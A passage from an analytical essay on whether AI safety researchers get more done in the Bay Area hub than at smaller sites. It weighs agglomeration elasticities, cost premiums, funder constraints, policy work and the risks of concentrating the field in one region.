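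The comparison with London is less certain, because the Bay Area could have anywhere from 1.6 to 6.6 times as many technical staff, depending on where Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep their safety teams. Job adverts suggest a ratio within that range. The undated LessWrong thread *alignment related jobs outside of london sf* counts 112 safety and policy roles on the 80,000 Hours job board, with 61 in San Francisco and 16 in London. If the staff ratio is also 3.8, an elasticity of 0.03 gives the Bay Area researcher a 4% advantage.

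Small sites may also have more potential colleagues nearby than the lists show, because university researchers write most safety papers. A city such as Montreal or Pittsburgh might have 100 where the lists include only a handful. With an elasticity of 0.03, the Bay Area's advantage would then be 4% rather than 8%, unless counting its own unlisted researchers restored the gap.

### What extra cost is the hub worth?

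A funder with a fixed budget gets the same amount of work from either place when the hub's extra output per researcher equals its extra cost:

(size ratio)^ε = cost ratio

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the break-even elasticity:

ε* = ln(cost ratio) / ln(size ratio)

Suppose a researcher costs 20% more in the Bay Area than at the site of 30. The Bay Area then produces more research per dollar if the true elasticity is above 0.075, which is the logarithm of 1.2 (0.182) divided by the logarithm of 340/30 (2.43). If a researcher there costs 30% more, the threshold is about 0.11.

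| Cost ratio, hub to other site | Hub 1.5 times as large | Hub 4 times as large | Hub 11 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| 1.08 | 0.19 | 0.056 | 0.032 |
| 1.20 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.075 |
| 1.35 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 1.60 | 1.16 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

A researcher living in Oakland costs about 8% more than one in a city with typical American rents. Compared with a site of 30, the break-even elasticity is 0.032, so close to 0.03 that neither location is clearly better. At San Francisco rents, the cost ratio is 1.34 and the break-even elasticity is 0.12. Only the Rochester estimate and some correlations for star inventors or very large clusters are that high. The last row covers a non-profit that has to match AI companies' pay, and nothing in the patent evidence would justify that expense for an ordinary researcher.

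Including compute lowers these figures considerably. The *Astra Fellowship* research budget of about $15,000 a month comes to $180,000 a year. Adding that to the cost of a researcher in either place cuts the premium to 4% in Oakland and 16% in San Francisco, and the break-even elasticities to about 0.015 and 0.061. These lower figures hold only if the hub raises the output of the whole project, including the compute, by the same percentage.

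Hub size makes little difference in the comparison with London. If the two places cost the same, any positive elasticity favours the Bay Area, but only by about 1%. If the Bay Area costs even 5% more, the elasticity must be 0.12 for the Bay Area to match London (first column).

These calculations count the costs to whoever pays the salaries. Part of the Bay Area's extra rent is a transfer to landlords, so the break-even elasticity for society as a whole is lower.

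### Could the next person add less even if costs did not matter?

In the earlier example where the gains from size stopped at 200 people, a newcomer added less in the hub even before subtracting costs. To see how early the gains would have to stop for the same to be true of the Bay Area, suppose that output per person rises with elasticity ε until a cluster has m people, then stays level.

In a hub larger than m, a newcomer produces A·m^ε and raises nobody else's output. At a site of 30, a newcomer contributes (1+ε)·A·30^ε, including the spillover. The newcomer therefore adds less in the hub if

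m/30 < (1+ε)^(1/ε)

For elasticities up to 0.07, the right-hand side is between 2.6 and 2.72, so the gains would have to run out before a cluster reached about 80 people. They would also have to last beyond 30 people, since otherwise the small site would have no spillovers either.

Even if the gains from cluster size ran out just past 30 people, a newcomer to the Bay Area would add only 6.5% less than one at the small site, assuming an elasticity of 0.07 up to that point. Wiebe's estimates don't support a limit that low, since the elasticity is higher in large clusters than in small ones, but they are correlations and cover inventors rather than AI safety researchers.

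One more researcher would also add less in the Bay Area if the elasticity were negative. At the −0.035 that Wiebe found for the less prolific 90% of inventors, a researcher there would produce 8% less than at the small site. AI safety groups choose from a very large pool of applicants, so their staff may be more like the most prolific 10%, but nobody seems to have checked this.

### Is the field short of money or of people?

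The break-even elasticity applies to a funder with more good applicants than it can pay. With $10 million a year, such a funder can employ 62 researchers in the cheaper city or 57 who live in Oakland. At an elasticity of 0.03, the 57 get as much done as the 62. At San Francisco rents, the same money employs 46 researchers, who get as much done as 50 in the cheaper city.

A funder with plenty of money and only 20 good candidates should compare output per person instead. In the hub, those 20 produce as much as 21.5 would elsewhere. The extra cost is about $250,000 a year in Oakland or $1.1 million in San Francisco, which is reasonable if the money would otherwise go unspent.

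Most funders are somewhere between these two, and can compare the cost of getting more research through a better location with the cost of hiring another researcher. San Francisco adds $54,600 to a researcher's yearly cost and 7.6% to their output, so each additional researcher-year of output costs about $720,000. In Oakland it costs about $163,000, roughly the same as hiring one more person in the cheaper city. The San Francisco premium makes sense only for a funder who cannot find another comparable researcher for less than $720,000.

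Large Western funders currently have more money than they can place. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026) writes that his employer, Coefficient Giving, expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026, and that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions more within several years. Most of that money was held up because few people were able to judge where it should go. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

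He was recruiting grantmakers at the time, and readers pushed back. Scott Alexander, a writer who sometimes evaluates grants for another fund, named five organisations that he thought could use an extra $10 million, among them METR, Apollo and MATS. lukeprog replied that some groups want to diversify their donors and find other money scarcer, some are waiting for a review, and some could do more good with extra money but not enough to clear the funder's bar. Even a funder with a billion dollars has such a bar, and spending on San Francisco rents has to clear it too.

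Experienced AI safety researchers are scarce. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a training programme for new researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that even organisations with funding lacked senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so they hired mainly people who could already work alone. MATS has an interest in the demand for researchers and chose whom to interview, but the finding is awkward for an organisation that trains newcomers, which makes it more believable.

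AI safety has plenty of beginners. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts on hiring, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Many also accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that they aren't limited by money or desks.

For an experienced researcher, output per person is usually the right comparison, and it slightly favours the Bay Area. A beginner is better off going wherever a willing mentor lives, even if that is Toronto, because the field is short of mentors and having one matters much more than the 8%.

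Grantmakers' time is also scarce, which favours places that already have organisations. According to lukeprog, finding a founder and helping to create a new group takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing grants. In the MATS interviews, employers trusted a reference from a colleague who had worked with a candidate more than credentials, interviews or publications. Such references are easier to get for someone who has spent a year in a Berkeley office than for an equally good researcher in Denver.

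None of this applies in China. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent safety work there has almost no money, and that there are only a handful of positions outside an underfunded PhD track. Charity rules make it hard for Chinese donors to fund independent groups. A funder who could legally support researchers in Beijing should look at output per dollar, and would probably find people who would otherwise work in another field.

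### Advantages of the Bay Area that do not come from its size

The calculation so far gives both places the same A. If the Bay Area has advantages unrelated to the number of safety researchers there, the break-even elasticity falls:

ε* = [ln(cost ratio) − ln(A ratio)] / ln(size ratio)

If such advantages raise output by 10%, a hub that costs 20% more than a 30-person site breaks even at an elasticity of 0.036 instead of 0.075. An advantage of 8% would offset Oakland's entire cost premium even if having more colleagues nearby added nothing to output.

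The AI companies are the most obvious advantage the Bay Area might offer. The MATS interviewees distinguished safety research from building safety measures into a company's products, where a change has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Nobody outside a leading company can study that second kind of work. But living nearby doesn't help much, because the companies fill most of those jobs from their own engineers. The advantage goes to employees, some of whom work in London.

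Mentors are a better argument for the Bay Area. The *Astra Fellowship* offers fellows in Berkeley weekly guidance from senior staff at organisations such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Constellation, which runs it, reports that over 80% of the first group now work full-time in AI safety, and MATS reports a similar figure for its alumni from before 2025. Neither figure separates Berkeley's effect from that of selection, since a programme that takes one applicant in thirty or forty would probably see most of its fellows do well wherever it was based.

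Access to compute need not depend on location. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines offered outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for work on models that anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Some funders choose to tie compute to a place, though. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* combines grants, offices and compute, and gives priority to people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin.

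Being in the Bay Area may also make it easier to keep up with the field. *What's the theory of change of "Come to the bay"*, a forum post, argues that knowledge of a field's people, projects, disagreements and latest developments is hard to get quickly at a distance, though its writer is unsure why. The gain probably varies by job. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, people who run programmes or advise donors need a wide network and a lot of unwritten knowledge, and its author credits a Bay Area fellowship with making that career possible. A theorist with a well-defined problem needs much less of that network and knowledge.

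Testimonials are weak evidence. Constellation's website quotes a researcher at Redwood Research who thinks the centre has the highest density of AI safety talent in the world. He may be right, but Constellation chose the quotation, and the density of talent doesn't show how much more the same person gets done there than elsewhere.

Visits can provide some of these benefits. 80,000 Hours' *Meet people* recommends travelling to a hub around a conference or local event, though it notes that this isn't practical for everyone. Constellation's *Visiting Fellow* programme brings people to Berkeley for three to six months and pays for travel and housing. Three months in a one-bedroom flat in Oakland cost $6,360, about half the $12,300 that basing a researcher permanently in the hub adds to their yearly cost, and the visitor still pays rent at home. A visit is therefore good value if most of the benefit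 comes early, which seems likely for meeting people and learning who works on what, but unlikely for daily collaboration.

### Policy work

The Bay Area is the wrong hub for most policy researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that people who work on American policy will probably have to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there, and that work on European Union policy usually requires being in Brussels. Some government posts also require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree, so the best applicant may not be eligible.

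The interviewees at MATS explained that much of what a policy researcher needs to know, such as which agency has which powers or when a proposal has a chance, comes from working inside government. In the formula, this means a higher A for capital cities. Cluster size also favors London over the Bay Area, since London has more policy staff. If policy researchers, like Moretti's inventors, gain mainly from others in their own field, the Bay Area's many technical staff would help them little.

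Some work has value only because of where it happens. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals with about $10 million in funding, argues that countries other than the United States and China could be independent evaluators of AI systems, or neutral parties who check that others keep an agreement. An evaluator in Berkeley could not be neutral in this way, however productive its staff.

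People who work on the internal policies of AI companies, or who explain technical results to officials, may still do better near the engineers.

### People who cannot or will not move

The two-site calculation compares what one person would add in each of two places, but for someone who won't move, the alternative to a nearby job is no job in the field. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* gives this as its first argument for opening sites in more cities. Mid-career people have homes and families, so they cannot move to the Bay Area as easily as recent graduates can, however much they care about the problem. The same is true of people who might found an organisation.

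The hub's advantage disappears if a few candidates refuse to move. Suppose a funder can offer 30 jobs either in the Bay Area or at a small new site in the candidates' own city. At an elasticity of 0.03, 28 people in the hub do slightly more work than 30 at the local site, and 27 do slightly less. So more work gets done at the local site if three of the 30 would leave the field rather than move. At an elasticity of 0.07, five would have to leave.

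This assumes that people who refuse to move can't be replaced. If the next candidate on the list is 90% as good, as is usual with beginners, the hub is still the better choice after three refusals. Experienced researchers are harder to replace and more likely to have children in school or a partner with a career. The people the field most lacks therefore overlap with those the hub is worst at attracting. That is the best argument against placing the next researcher in the Bay Area by default, although *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* gives no figures for how many people turn down jobs because they would have to move.

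Remote work weakens the argument. Of the 112 roles in the LessWrong thread, 35 were outside San Francisco and London or were remote. The contributor's employer, the Center on Long-Term Risk, preferred fellows to come to London but had taken one fully remote fellow. People with such jobs can stay in the field without living near a hub, though they have fewer people to talk to. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* suggests that a shared office in their city would make them more productive.

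### Opening another site

Adding a researcher to an existing small site is cheap, but opening a new site has fixed costs that can cancel out the savings on rent when few researchers share them.

Suppose a new site needs two people to run it, at $120,000 each. With 30 researchers, that adds $8,000 per researcher and reduces the saving over Oakland from $12,300 to $4,300. With ten researchers, it adds $24,000 each, and the site costs about $12,000 more per researcher than Oakland. A Berkeley office with a spare desk can add one researcher without hiring another manager.

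The two managers may also be harder to find than the money to pay them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists senior operations staff among the most difficult people to hire, because most candidates are either committed beginners or experienced people with little interest in the field. Someone who could launch a site well could probably run an existing organisation instead, allowing it to hire more researchers. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* acknowledges this, and adds that a city needs a hub before its community can grow but needs a community before anyone can justify a hub. The first people to move there gain little from arriving early.

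A new site doesn't need to be large to hold working teams. The average organisation on the 2025 technical list has about nine people, so a site of 30 could hold three or four organisations. But a small site might fall below the size at which researchers gain from proximity. If Wiebe's estimates carry over to AI safety, ten or twenty people in a city with no one else in the field might gain almost nothing from being near each other.

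Supporters of new sites often expect the benefits to come later, once the site has grown. Under the formula, growing from 30 to 120 people raises each person's output by 4% at an elasticity of 0.03 and by 10% at 0.07. A high elasticity makes the future site more attractive, but it also makes today's hub more attractive, which weakens the reason to send people away from the Bay Area now. If the elasticity is low, there is no reason to expect a grown site to be much better than a new one.

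Growth is a better argument for new hubs when it brings in new people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical staff have increased by about 21% a year. If that continued for five years, the field would add roughly 1,000 technical posts to the 620 on the 2025 list. Filling them all with people willing to live in two or three expensive cities may be difficult. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* lists Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal as cities with many technology workers and no safety hub. It describes a Boston site as long overdue, but recommends waiting in Seattle until more people there are interested. Waiting seems safer for most cities, since an office that opens after twenty local people have asked for one avoids the first-mover problem.

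### Relying on one region and one industry

Concentration can also lead a whole field to make the same mistakes at once. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* warns that too much concentration leads to groupthink, and claims that the British and Bay Area communities already have different priorities and improve each other's work by arguing. Foresight Institute makes a similar argument for funding separate hubs, saying that AI already concentrates computing power, talent and decisions in too few places.

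The worry is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. Neither source measures whether people in different places choose different problems, and the Soviet case suggests that distance alone may not be enough to make their choices differ. A second site would probably produce more disagreement if it had its own funders and recruited different kinds of people, such as civil servants or academics.

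The field depends on money from the AI industry at least as much as on a region. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of donations, which she put at $40 billion a year, depended on two companies going public. Anthropic had gone public by late November, according to Chen (2026) in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*.

Chen asked colleagues how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% and thought it was, if anything, too low. Chen suspects that large donors outside the companies are also heavily exposed to AI. One commenter thought this might not matter much, since a crash would probably slow AI development and make safety money less urgent.

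Moving researchers to Toronto doesn't reduce this risk if the same donors pay for them there. The budgets of the British institute and the Canadian programme don't depend on AI share prices, at least not directly, because governments fund them. A funder worried about a crash should therefore care more about who else pays for a site than where it is. A crash would also reduce hiring by AI companies and probably lower rents in San Francisco, so the hub would become cheaper just as money became scarce.

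A separate problem arises when a hub's best-paid jobs are at the companies its researchers study. A researcher at an independent evaluator in San Francisco who expects to work for one of those companies later could hesitate to criticise it. Working elsewhere would reduce that pressure a little, and a well-funded independent employer would reduce it more.

### How far does evidence from patents and wages carry over?

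Nearly every elasticity in these calculations comes from studies of people unlike AI safety researchers. In Moretti's data, 91% of the patents came from inventors at private firms and 4% from inventors at universities. AI safety researchers work for charities, governments, universities and companies. They mostly produce papers, tests of models, software and advice, and seldom patent anything.

The elasticity may be lower for AI safety researchers. A firm has reason to keep an invention secret until it files for a patent, so outsiders may first hear of it from neighbours. Safety researchers publish quickly, often in blog posts that people in Seattle can read as soon as people in Berkeley can. In the closest evidence from academic science, on the mathematicians who left Russia, colleagues in the same department also had little effect.

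Other evidence points to a higher elasticity. Moretti found that inventors who moved to larger clusters cited more prior patents, especially local ones, which fits the idea that they learned from the people around them. That result is open to the same doubts about sorting as the rest of his paper. Computer scientists, whose field is closest to technical AI safety, also had a higher elasticity than inventors as a whole. Talking in person is probably still the best way for researchers to share ideas they have not yet written down, including failed experiments.

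Moretti also reports that the ten cities with the most computer-science inventors had 69% of them in 2007. The top ten cities' share had risen since 1971 in computer science and in the other fields he lists, so inventors or their employers were still paying to be near each other after the internet had made distance easier to bridge. But his data end before video calls and shared documents became part of ordinary research, and well before AI tools did.

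Those tools could change who benefits from a hub. The organisations MATS interviewed expect to need fewer junior people to carry out experiments within two to five years, and more people who can judge which experiments to run. If they are right, a project will spend a larger share of its money on computing, and the rent premium will matter less. Good colleagues might matter more, since judgement is hard to learn from papers.

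The formula is also harder to apply because the field is small. An elasticity describes an average over thousands of inventors, while a hub of 340 people has perhaps a dozen working on any one narrow topic. Whether a newcomer in AI control does better in Berkeley probably depends on a few particular people at Redwood Research and whether they have time to talk, which the formula doesn't account for. The formula is more useful to a funder placing 50 people than to one placing a single specialist.

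Evidence from wages applies least well to AI safety research. Economists use wages to measure output because competing employers tend to pay people roughly what they are worth to the business. But charities pay what their donors allow, and a higher salary in the Bay Area may only reflect what it takes to keep someone from joining an AI company.
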